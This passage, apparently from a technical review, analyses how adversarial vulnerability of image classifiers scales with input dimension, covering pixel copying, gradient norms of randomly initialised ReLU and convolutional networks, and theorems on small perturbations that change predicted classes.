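If the weights keep the same alignment with the image as it grows, Tanay and Griffin are right that the ratio of the shift to the clean score stays constant. If the signs of the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and cos θ typically has size 1/√d. The clean score then grows only as √d while the shift grows as d, so the ratio grows as √d.

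With s = 0.25 and ε = 1/255, the shift divided by the size of the clean score is:

| Input dimension d | Constant alignment (cos θ = 0.1) | Typical alignment with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 3,072 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 150,528 | 0.16 | 6.1 |

With random signs, the attacker can typically overturn the score once d exceeds about 4,000, but under constant alignment this budget is not enough at any image size.

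This calculation requires centred pixels because raw pixel values are never negative. If the weights are positive on average, w · x can grow in proportion to d simply because every image is fairly bright. The bias cancels that common part of the score, which does not help separate the classes.

Training fits the weights to the data rather than choosing them at random. At both image sizes, the SVM weights looked like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. Enlarging the digits also enlarges this pattern, which would keep the alignment roughly constant and explains why the per-pixel change stayed nearly the same.

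Tanay and Griffin also built an extreme case from 100-by-100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned weights close to zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel, to reach the decision boundary. The same would be true at any resolution. A person would also see the altered image as halfway between the two classes, so this model has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, even though it is perfectly linear and d = 10,000.

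The random case is closer to a neural network before training, when its weights have no relation to the images. A trained network may lie anywhere between the two cases, since training can align some weights with the classes and leave others near their random starting values.

### Copying pixels with matched weights

Suppose each pixel is copied k times and each copy gets 1/k of the original weight. A pixel with value x and weight w originally contributed wx to the score, and its k copies together contribute k × (w/k) × x = wx. Every image therefore keeps the same score and predicted class.

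The absolute weights of the copies also add up to the absolute value of the original weight, so the L1 norm is unchanged. A given per-pixel budget then shifts the score by the same amount. Here is an example with two pixels, k = 4 and a bias of −1:

| | Original | Four copies of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.9 four times, 0.2 four times |
| Weights | 2 and −1 | 0.5 four times, −0.25 four times |
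| Score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 norm of weights | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest per-pixel change that reaches the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L2 norm of weights | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Measured in L2, the classifier has become twice as robust, even though it makes the same predictions and the same per-pixel attack defeats it. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes its prediction grows by a factor of √k, which the conversion rule accounts for.

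Keeping the original weights on all the copies and multiplying the bias by four would not change the per-pixel robustness either. The clean score and the shift would both become four times as large. The shift would therefore grow in proportion to d, as Goodfellow and colleagues predicted, but the attacker would have to move the score four times as far.

The weights don't have to be divided equally among the copies. The copies always have identical values in clean images, so only the sum of their weights affects the clean score. Weights of 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 add up to 2, as four weights of 0.5 do, but their L1 norm is 4 instead of 2. An attacker can exploit the larger norm by changing each copy separately. A trained network can have uneven weights like these if its initial weights persist through training.

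Shafahi and colleagues extended the idea from linear models to all classifiers. They enlarged images by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that if an L2 budget of ε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the original images with probability at least p, then a budget of bε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the enlarged images with at least the same probability, and that the converse also holds.

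The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

1. To classify a small image with a large-image classifier, copy each pixel into a block first. A perturbation of length ε in the small image becomes one of length bε in the large image.
2. To classify a large image with a small-image classifier, average each block first. A perturbation of length bε in the large image becomes one of length at most ε in the small image.

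The same argument works for a per-pixel budget without rescaling, because copying pixels preserves the largest change and averaging cannot increase it. Copying therefore does not alter the best achievable robustness. A network that becomes easier to fool per pixel after training on copied images is less robust than a classifier that averages each block.

The theorem is about the best possible classifier, which ordinary training may not find. Shafahi and colleagues saw extra vulnerability in ordinarily trained networks on enlarged digits, and they attribute it to weaknesses in the training process.

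### Ways of enlarging an input

Researchers enlarge inputs in several ways, which differ in how much information they add and in how far apart they leave the images.

| Method | L2 distance between images | New information about the class | What a comparison can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying pixels | Grows as √d | None | Whether the classifier fails to use the averaging that would keep its robustness constant |
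| Interpolating pixels | Grows roughly as √d | None when enlarging | Much the same, with smooth transitions between pixels |
| Padding with a constant border | Stays the same | None | Whether the classifier responds to inputs that never vary in the data |
| Keeping more real detail | Grows roughly as √d | Possibly some | Whether vulnerability rises with resolution in realistic images |
| Adding independent features | Depends on the size of the features | Possibly a lot | Whether many weak clues make a classifier accurate but fragile |

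Interpolation isolates the effect of input dimension d only when it enlarges the original images, because shrinking an image removes detail. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized three collections of small images and trained networks at each size. Robustness mostly fell as the images grew, but under most attacks it was also poor at the smallest sizes. Accuracy on clean images fell at those sizes too, and they suggest that networks overfit when the input is very small. The change in robustness there could therefore come from the lost detail, from overfitting or from d.

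When the input grows through padding, a fixed L2 budget is more suitable than a fixed per-pixel budget. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156 but leaves the L2 distance between any two digits the same. A fixed per-pixel budget would therefore let the attacker's L2 perturbation grow by 21% relative to the distance between digits.

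Even measured in L2, convolutional networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. The perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to a given low level fell as the border widened, then levelled off. A linear classifier that gives the border no weight would be just as robust as before, whichever budget the attacker used. The border is identical in every image and cannot help identify a digit, so the extra vulnerability must come from how the trained network responds to the larger input.

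Haldar and colleagues also ran simulations that embedded a 100-dimensional signal in inputs of increasing dimension d. The L-infinity budget needed for a successful attack fell as d grew. When they multiplied this budget by √d, the trend resembled the one for L2 attacks. Much of the fall in the L-infinity budget therefore came from the growing number of coordinates that the attacker could change.

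Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard copying pixels as an artificial way to make a large image, so they shrink high-resolution photographs instead. This keeps the subject matter constant and gives realistic images at each size. But the larger versions may contain fine detail that helps classification, so d is not the only thing that changes.

Haldar and colleagues estimated how the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches changes with resolution. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby images differ. Between 64 by 64 and 320 by 320 pixels, d grew 25-fold. One estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed at 12, and two others rose by less than 10%, from 20.9 to 22.8 and from 28.9 to 31.3. By these measures, most of the added inputs are redundant, so shrinking photographs is more like copying pixels than it might seem. However,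 the added inputs could still contain new detail that helps to separate the classes, even with an almost constant intrinsic dimension.

Adding independent features can make a classifier both more accurate and more fragile. Suppose each feature averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that weights every feature equally is right 54% of the time with 100 features and 99.9% of the time with 100,000.

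An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 reverses the sign of each feature's average. Accuracy under attack is 46% with 100 features and 0.1% with 100,000. The average clean score and the shift caused by the attack both grow in proportion to the number of features, d, so their ratio is constant, as in Tanay and Griffin's objection. Accuracy under attack still falls because the random noise in both the clean and attacked scores averages out as d grows.

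With the extra features, a classifier can be accurate using differences smaller than the attacker's budget. Copying pixels cannot achieve this, because the copies repeat the same noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so higher resolution adds far fewer independent features than the increase in d.

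## Why gradients of untrained deep networks grow with the square root of input dimension

How far a per-pixel attack can move a score depends on how fast the weights shrink as the input dimension d grows. In a trained network this rate has to be measured, but in an untrained network it follows from the distribution the developer chooses for the random starting weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that with the usual distribution, the shift for a single neuron grows in proportion to √d. They proved that the same rate holds for a large class of deep networks.

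### One neuron with d inputs

A neuron in an untrained network multiplies each of its d inputs by a random weight with mean zero and adds up the results. If the inputs have a mean square of 1 and each weight has a variance of v, the output has a variance of d × v. With v = 1, a typical output would have a magnitude of about 28 for d = 784 and 388 for d = 150,528. A deep network repeats this step at every layer, so its signals would soon become unmanageably large.

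Developers therefore set v to 1/d, which gives the output a variance of 1 for any number of inputs. This is variance-preserving initialization. The weights then have a typical size of 1/√d. If they are Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8/√d and their L1 norm is about 0.8√d, so the sign perturbation moves the output by

shift = ε × 0.8√d

With ε = 0.007, the budget from the GoogLeNet example, the shift is 0.16 for d = 784 and 2.2 for d = 150,528, which is 14 times as large. If the average size of the weights stayed constant as d grew, the shift would be 192 times as large.

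The output for a clean image keeps its size because the d contributions partly cancel, whereas those of a sign perturbation all add up.

### Derivatives as sums over paths

In a deep network, an input value affects a score through many weights. The chain rule organises them into paths. A path starts at one input, passes through a series of connected neurons and ends at the score. Along the way it may meet rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. A path is active if every ReLU on it is passing its signal on. The derivative of the score with respect to an input is then

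derivative = sum, over all active paths from that input, of the product of the weights along the path

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make five assumptions about the network:

1. A ReLU follows every neuron except the inputs, and it blocks the signal half the time, independently of the weights.
2. The neurons form layers, and no path crosses the same layer twice.
3. Every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron.
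4. Weights in different layers are independent.
5. Two different weights that leave the same neuron are uncorrelated.

The variance includes a factor of 2 because a ReLU halves the mean square of its input, and doubling the variance compensates. This rule is He initialization, the usual choice for ReLU networks, and following it satisfies the three assumptions about the weights. The assumption about ReLUs is harder to accept, because whether a ReLU blocks a signal depends on the weights that feed it.

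### A two-layer example

Take a network with d inputs, h hidden neurons and one score. Let w_ji be the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, with variance 2/d, and let v_j be the weight from hidden neuron j to the score. Since no ReLU follows the score in this example, v_j needs a variance of only 1/h. Let s_j be 1 if the ReLU of hidden neuron j passes its signal on and 0 if it does not. Then

derivative with respect to input i = v₁s₁w₁ᵢ + v₂s₂w₂ᵢ + … + v_h s_h w_hi

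There is one term for each of the h paths. The derivative is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average over random draws is zero, and its typical size comes from the average of its square. Squaring the sum produces h squared terms and many cross terms, such as v₁v₂s₁s₂w₁ᵢw₂ᵢ. The cross terms average to zero because v₁ and v₂ are independent and each has mean zero. Each squared term averages

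1/h × 1/2 × 2/d = 1/(hd)

where the 1/2 is the chance that the ReLU is passing its signal on. There are h such terms, so the mean squared derivative is 1/d. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, for example, each path contributes 1/78,400, and the 100 paths together contribute 1/784.

The width of the hidden layer cancels out because a wider layer has more paths, but the initialization rule makes the weights on each one smaller. Extra depth cancels in the same way. A second hidden layer of k neurons multiplies the number of paths by k and divides the average square of each path's product by k.

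The cross terms vanish in deeper networks for a similar reason. Two different paths from the same input must separate at some neuron, and the two weights on which they leave it are uncorrelated with mean zero, so their product averages to zero. Weights in other layers are independent of these two, so the whole cross term also averages to zero.

Each of the d derivatives has a mean square of 1/d, so the squared L2 norm of the gradient averages 1. A typical derivative has size 1/√d, so the L1 norm, which sums the d absolute values, grows as √d. The table assumes that the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, as they are in a wide network.

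| Input dimension d | Typical derivative | L2 norm of gradient | L1 norm of gradient | Shift in score at ε = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.036 | 1 | 22 | 0.16 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 1 | 44 | 0.31 |
| 150,528 | 0.0026 | 1 | 310 | 2.2 |

To first order, a sign perturbation therefore changes the output of an untrained deep network about as much as it changes the output of a single neuron given the same image.

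### From the scores to the loss

The cross-entropy loss combines the gradients of all the class scores. Let q_k be the probability that the network gives to class k, and let c be the correct class. The loss rises at rate q_k with the score of a wrong class and falls at rate 1 − q_c with the score of the correct class. The gradients of different scores are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up:

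mean squared derivative of the loss = [(1 − q_c)² + sum of q_k² over the wrong classes] ÷ d

For an untrained network that gives ten classes equal probability, the bracket is 0.9. If the correct class had a probability of 0.99 and the other nine shared the rest equally, the bracket would be 0.00011, and the loss gradient would be 90 times smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that reducing ordinary classification error remains a valid defence. But a confident prediction lies on a flat part of the loss curve, so the bracket can shrink without any change in how steeply the scores respond to the input.

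If the network's confidence does not change with d, the loss gradient depends on d in the same way as the score gradients. For fully connected networks, the theorem shows that the gradient's dual norm scales as d^(1/q − 1/2). This is √d for the L1 norm, which is the relevant norm when the change to each pixel is limited, and constant for the L2 norm.

The paper combines this with its rule for converting budgets and concludes that the first-order rise in loss grows as √d for every norm. Under an L2 budget, all of this growth comes from the budget increasing with d.

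These theorems show that the first-order increase in loss grows with input dimension. The paper describes them as results about vulnerability, but an untrained classifier has no accuracy above chance for an attack to reduce.

### Why the architecture drops out

For networks with an arbitrary pattern of connections, the proof uses a random walk. The walk starts at the score and moves backwards to one of the current neuron's inputs, each with equal probability, until it reaches an input value. The probability of a path is the product, over its neurons, of 1 divided by the neuron's number of inputs.

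Under the five assumptions, this probability equals the path's average squared contribution to the derivative. Each weight contributes a factor of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, and each ReLU contributes a factor of 1/2. The mean squared derivative with respect to an input value therefore equals the probability that the walk ends at that input.

The walk must end at one of the inputs, so these probabilities add up to 1. The score's gradient therefore has an average squared L2 norm of 1, whatever the network's depth, widths or pattern of connections. Architecture affects only how this total is divided among the inputs.

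The L1 norm does depend on that division. If a network used only 784 fixed pixels, the walk would never reach the others, and enlarging the image would not increase the L1 norm. To rule this out, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add a symmetry condition. It considers all paths from an input to the score and counts the incoming connections of each neuron on each path. This collection of counts must be the same for every input. The walk then reaches each input with probability 1/d, and the L1 norm grows as √d.

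Fully connected networks satisfy the condition exactly. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, satisfy it except near the borders. Without padding, a 3-by-3 filter covers a corner pixel once and an interior pixel nine times. If a fully connected layer follows, the walk ends at the corner pixel only a ninth as often as at an interior pixel. Padding that mirrors the image or wraps it around reduces this imbalance. Strided layers, in which the filter skips positions, satisfy the condition if the layer's size is a multiple of the stride.

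The argument can also apply to convolutional networks, even though their filter weights do not shrink when the image grows. A 3-by-3 filter on a colour image has 27 inputs at any resolution, but the shrinking can happen later in the network.

Suppose a greyscale image has P pixels, a single 3-by-3 filter produces P outputs, and a final layer combines them into a score. The filter weights have a variance of 2/9 and the final weights a variance of 1/P. An interior pixel reaches the score through nine paths, each with an average square of 2/9 × 1/2 × 1/P = 1/(9P). These sum to 1/P, as in a fully connected network. A larger image gives the final layer more inputs, so its weights are smaller.

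The theorem also applies to convolutions, even though they share weights, because it does not require all the weights in a layer to be independent. Two connections from the same pixel to different outputs use different entries of a filter, or different filters, and these weights are uncorrelated. The result therefore holds for any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers, strided or not, that satisfies the assumptions.

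### The dependence of ReLUs on the weights

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proves the result for fully connected networks without assuming that ReLUs are independent of the weights. His argument uses the symmetry of the random weights:

1. Take one neuron and reverse the signs of all its incoming weights and its bias.
2. The neuron's total input changes sign, so a ReLU that was passing its signal on now blocks it, and the reverse.
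3. The squared weights stay the same, and the two versions of the neuron are equally likely.
4. Exactly one of the two versions passes the signal on, so the ReLU halves the average squared contribution.

The mean squared derivative is exactly 1/d at any width and depth. This removes the most doubtful assumption, at least for fully connected networks.

A mean over random draws can still describe individual networks badly. Hanin also shows that the average fourth power of a derivative is at least

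(2/d²) × exp(½ × the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers)

For 50 hidden layers of ten neurons each, the sum is 5 and the bound is about 24/d², compared with an average fourth power of 3/d² for a Gaussian variable with variance 1/d. In narrow, deep networks, a few draws therefore have very large derivatives, and many others have derivatives well below 1/√d. With layers of 1,000 neurons, the sum would be 0.05 and this effect would be slight.

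*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for wide networks. Take a network with Gaussian weights and L hidden layers of N neurons each. If N is larger than a constant times L² × ln(eL), then at any fixed nonzero input, the L1 norm of the score's gradient lies between two constant multiples of d with high probability. The chance of an exception falls exponentially with d or with N/L², whichever is smaller.

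The rate is d rather than √d because their first-layer weights have a variance of 2/N, which does not depend on the input dimension. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, converts the bounds to the usual He initialization by multiplying them by 1/√d. The growth is then proportional to √d, and this holds for almost every random draw, not just on average.

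Dirksen and colleagues also justify treating the ReLUs as independent. At a fixed input, replacing the ReLU states with coin tosses independent of the weights doesn't change the distribution of the gradient. The replacement can fail only if some layer has no active neurons, which is extremely unlikely in a wide network.

For networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues find that the largest L1 norm of the gradient an attacker could reach by choosing the input exceeds the usual value by a factor of only √ln(eL), up to a constant. This factor is 1.8 for 10 hidden layers and 2.4 for 100. But the proof requires the width N to be at least of the order of d × L⁶ × ln(eL). Even for 784 inputs and three hidden layers, that is more than a million neurons per layer, so the theorem does not directly cover networks of practical size.

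### Average pooling

Convolutional networks usually reduce the number of pixels from layer to layer. A strided convolution does this with random weights, so the theorem covers it. An average-pooling layer instead replaces each block of neighbouring values with their mean, so each value in a block of size *a* has a fixed weight of 1/*a*.

The square of that weight is 1/a². A random weight into a neuron with a inputs would contribute 2/a, or 1/a after the ReLU. Average pooling therefore divides the average squared contribution of every path by an extra factor of a. For blocks that do not overlap, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that pooling layers over a₁, a₂, …, a_n values give

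- an L2 norm of the score's gradient proportional to 1/√(a₁a₂…a_n)
- a typical derivative proportional to 1/√(d × a₁a₂…a_n)

For example, three layers of 2-by-2 average pooling should make the gradient √(4 × 4 × 4) = 8 times smaller than strided layers would.

If average pooling alone reduces an image to one value per channel, the product of the block sizes equals the number of pixels. Larger images then need more pooling, and the L1 norm stops growing with d. The paper concludes that such a network should be completely robust. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that the first-order effect of a per-pixel attack would stop increasing with image size.

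Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network had six convolutional layers with 64 output channels, and a layer that halved the image's width and height after every second convolution. For the halving layers, they compared average pooling, strided layers and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. They trained 20 networks of each type. All the networks ended with an average over the remaining positions in each channel.

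The three types had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but the average-pooling networks were the most robust. With 20 networks per type, this is good evidence that the choice of pooling layer matters. The improvement was smaller than the theorem predicts because training undid much of the expected advantage. After training, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times as large as at initialization, while the strided networks showed no such increase. The researchers suggest that average-pooling networks depart further from the theorem's assumptions during training, but they do not know why.

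The experiment used a single image size, so it could not show whether average pooling removes the growth with d. The networks also used batch normalization, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why smaller starting weights do not help

Smaller starting weights would reduce the network's response to an attack, but they would reduce its response to a clean image by the same factor. For a single neuron, weights of typical size 1/d would keep the attacker's shift constant as d grows, but the neuron's output for a clean image would then have a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.0026 for d = 150,528. Later layers could restore the signal with larger weights, but this would also restore the gradient.

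Shrinking the weights in every layer makes a deep network impossible to train. Halving all the weights of a 20-layer ReLU network without biases divides its scores, and their input gradients, by 2²⁰, or about a million.

*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) gives this rule for wide networks: if each weight has variance σ² divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the mean squared gradient is multiplied by σ²/2 at each ReLU layer on the way back from the output. He initialization sets σ² to 2, so the factor is 1. With σ² = 1.8, the factor is 0.9, and after 100 layers the mean squared gradient is about 0.00003 of its original size. With σ² = 1, it is less than 10⁻³⁰ of its original size.

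Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights. If the gradient vanishes, the early layers barely change. If σ² is above 2, the gradient explodes instead. A very deep network can therefore be trained only from a narrow range of starting weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that weights in this range give an input gradient whose L1 norm grows as √d.

Even if the network could train with smaller weights, they would not make its initial predictions more robust. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor only rescales the scores, so the same perturbations still change the predicted class.

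De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove lower bounds on the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, and these bounds do not depend on the variances of the weights and biases.

### Residual connections, normalization and great depth

Many modern networks contain residual connections, which add a layer's input directly to the output of a later layer. These connections have a fixed weight of 1, which violates the assumption that weights are random with a set variance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to residual networks but do not prove it.

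Path counting suggests that residual connections would make the gradient larger, but that its L1 norm would still grow as √d if the number of blocks stayed the same. In a residual block, the gradient can travel back through the fixed connection or through the random layers beside it. The cross terms between the two routes average to zero, so if each route preserves the gradient's mean square, the block doubles that mean square. Sixteen blocks would multiply the L2 norm by √(2¹⁶) = 256.

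Kumano and colleagues analyse wide random networks with and without residual connections, using first-layer weights with variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. They bound the largest change in output that an attacker can cause. For an L2 budget, the bound for any single output does not depend on d, which is consistent with a gradient whose L2 norm stays constant as d grows. They found the bounds to be tight in experiments.

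Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images, has a stronger effect. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) shows that it makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in wide untrained networks without residual connections. Changing the activation function or the variance of the starting weights does not prevent this. The size of the gradient is therefore no longer independent of depth. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) describes √d growth in batch-normalized networks as a conjecture based on a scaling analysis.

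Attention layers, the main component of transformers, also do not meet all five assumptions, because they compute the weights between positions from the input. The path-counting proof requires weights that are random and fixed in advance.

Even when a very deep network satisfies the assumptions, ε times the L1 norm of its gradient can greatly overestimate what an attacker achieves with a step of realistic size. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows as a sufficiently high power of d, and therefore has essentially no adversarial examples. The mean squared derivative can still be 1/d, because the function can level off or turn back a short distance away.

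The same paper finds that random networks of constant depth behave very much like random linear functions, so the gradient is a much better guide to how their output changes with the input.

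## When large gradients change the predicted class in random networks

A large gradient at one image does not prove that a nearby image gets a different class, because the margin may be large or the gradient may change along the way. For example, the function 1 + 0.001 × sin(1000t) never falls below 0.999, even though its slope of 1 at t = 0 would bring it to zero at t = −1 if the slope stayed constant.

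In a two-class network with a single score f(x), the sign of f(x) determines the class. If the pixel values have an RMS size of 1, the input's Euclidean length ‖x‖ is √d. Under variance-preserving initialization, both the score and the L2 norm of its gradient are then about 1. If the gradient were constant, a step of length 1 would typically bring the score to zero. This step is 3.6% of the input's length for d = 784 and 0.26% for d = 150,528. Since 2020, theorists have proved that steps of about this length do change the class for a growing range of random networks.

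### Following the gradient as it turns

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. They proved that, for any fixed nonzero input x, following this flow along a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the score with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

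Gradient flow can turn with the gradient, so the proof only has to show that the gradient never becomes too short:

1. With ‖x‖ = √d, the score at x is very unlikely to exceed √(ln d).
2. A path of this length changes each layer's signals only slightly, so few of the clearly active neurons switch off.
3. A random weight matrix with many more columns than rows remains well behaved when ReLUs switch off some of its columns. This keeps the gradient's length above a positive constant everywhere the path can reach.
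4. The score therefore changes at a steady minimum rate and crosses zero.

The third step is the reason for the shrinking layers. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the theorem would hold without them.

The theorem holds for any fixed input, so it assumes nothing about how the images are distributed. It applies even when another classifier could do the same task robustly, so the vulnerability comes from the network's weights.

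### Why a single step is enough

For networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that the attacker needs to compute the gradient only once. Their network has k hidden neurons with activation function ψ:

f(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + … + a_kψ(w_k · x)]

The entries of each weight vector w_j are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and each a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When ‖x‖ = √d, every w_j · x has variance 1, so the typical size of the score does not depend on d or k.

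The proof combines three bounds, all of which hold with high probability:

1. **Output.** The score adds k terms with random signs and divides by √k, so its size stays below some constant A.
2. **Gradient.** The gradient is a similar sum of the vectors w_j, each about 1 in length, so its own length stays above some constant G.
3. **Change in gradient.** Anywhere within distance r of x, the gradient differs from its value at x by a vector of length at most Δ, and Δ becomes small as d grows.

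A step of length r against the gradient lowers a positive score by at least r × (G − Δ). The class changes once this decrease exceeds A. With A = 2, G = 0.7 and Δ = 0.1, a step of length 3.4 is enough. When d = 150,528, that is less than 1% of the input's length.

Bounding the change in the gradient is the hardest part of the proof. If ψ is smooth, the curvature of the score along one fixed direction is typically about 1/d, because each (w_j · u)² is about 1/d for a unit vector u and the random signs make the terms partly cancel. But the bound has to hold in every direction, and a grid covering all directions needs exponentially many points in d. The largest of that many Gaussian values is about √d times a typical one, so the greatest curvature is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 therefore barely changes the gradient, and the score stays nearly linear over any distance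 much shorter than √d.

A ReLU has no curvature, but the network's gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. A step of length r typically changes a neuron's input by only r/√d, while that input is typically about 1 in size. If the step has length 4, is at right angles to x and does not depend on the weights, it switches about 4.5% of the neurons when d = 784 and 0.3% when d = 150,528. The attacker's step does depend on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the effect of every step the attacker could take. For ReLUs, their proof applies only to networks with somewhat more hidden neurons than inputs, but fewer than about exp(d^0.24).

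They also tested 100 random networks at each size, with 100 inputs per network. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a single gradient step changed the predicted class of every input. The required step size and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and k varied. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though deeper ones needed larger d and k for every attack to succeed. This is good evidence that the scaling holds at modest sizes.

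For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues add that the attacker could use the direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k instead of the gradient. This direction does not depend on the image, so the attacker could prepare one perturbation in advance and add or subtract it as needed.

### How often a step of a given length succeeds

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function. They follow the score only along the gradient, so they do not need to control it in every direction around x. Because the gradient depends on the same weights as the score, they separate the part of the weights that determines the neurons' inputs at x from the rest, which is still independent and Gaussian.

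Their limit formula also gives the attack's success rate. In a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the score is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the gradient's length. A step of length r therefore changes the class whenever the score is within r standard deviations of zero. This happens for 68% of random networks when r = 1, 95% when r = 2 and 99.7% when r = 3.

Because the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, a sign perturbation has to be about 1.25 times as long as a step along the gradient to move the score equally far. The linear approximation of Bubeck and colleagues holds in every direction, so it also covers sign perturbations. The table shows the perturbation sizes that change the class in 95% of random networks, in units of the RMS pixel value.

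| Input dimension d | Length of input | L2 step needed | Step as a share of input length | Sign perturbation: change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 2 | 7.1% | 0.090 |
| 3,072 | 55 | 2 | 3.6% | 0.045 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.0065 |

### Deeper networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. In the proof, the change in gradient is a sum with one term per layer. Each term depends on the few neurons that switch in that layer.

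Narrow layers make the proof easier. The inputs an attacker can reach fill a d-dimensional ball, but after a layer of 100 neurons, their activations can differ in at most 100 independent directions, so the proof has to cover far fewer possibilities in later layers.

The perturbation is still about ‖x‖/√d, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with depth. But for ℓ hidden layers, the proof requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to have at least (Cℓ × ln of the largest width)^(240ℓ) neurons, where C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, a network with one hidden layer as wide as its input would need about 10⁷⁸⁰ neurons. The theorem therefore describes a mathematical limit, and the evidence for networks of practical size comes from experiments.

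The number of layers also has to stay limited. The same paper's example of an almost constant network has at least d³ layers, or about 482 million for d = 784. Montanari and Wu point out that this network gives every input the same class. If a very deep network instead assigned a substantial share of inputs to each class, high-dimensional geometry would guarantee adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu expect a single gradient step to be less likely to find them, because the score becomes rougher as depth increases.

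### Convolutional networks

Daniely (2025) used a different approach, based on rotations, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*. He treats the channel values at each position, such as a pixel's red, green and blue, as a vector and rotates all these vectors in the same way. The random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new filters. Both signs of the score should therefore be common among the rotated inputs. When there are many channels, almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign.

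The argument works for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width, but it does not provide a way to find the perturbation. The size of the guaranteed perturbation depends on the number of channels, c, rather than the total number of inputs. It is about ‖x‖/√c in the worst case and, if there are more positions than channels, about ‖x‖/c for a typical input. A colour photograph has only 3 channels, so neither size is small relative to ‖x‖.

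In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the total number of input values. They proved that one gradient step of constant length changes the class with probability at least 95%. Their proof uses the same three bounds as the proof for a single hidden layer. To control the change in gradient, they bound how much a random convolution can stretch a signal. They obtain this bound by splitting the signal into spatial frequencies, which a convolution processes separately.

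This theorem requires a smooth activation function, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for ReLUs. A bigger restriction for images is that the number of channels in every layer, including the input, must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. Enlarging a colour photograph adds positions but leaves it with three channels, so the theorem does not cover that case.

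### The same distance as a robustness guarantee

De Palma and colleagues instead asked how close the nearest change of class can be. They considered networks whose hidden layers become infinitely wide. The scores of any set of images then have a joint Gaussian distribution, so the score is a Gaussian process.

For these networks, the typical size of the score is at least proportional to ‖x‖, and the typical difference between the scores of two images is at most proportional to the distance between them. The scores of two images a distance r apart therefore typically differ by at most about r/√d times their typical size. An attacker can choose the worst image within the budget, so the researchers also bound the largest difference over all images within it. This adds only logarithmic factors when the budget limits the L1 norm, and they convert the result to other norms.

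The distances below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Norm | Distance to the nearest change of class | Size of the input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | √d | d | 1/√d |
| L2 | 1 | √d | 1/√d |
| L-infinity | 1/√d | 1 | 1/√d |

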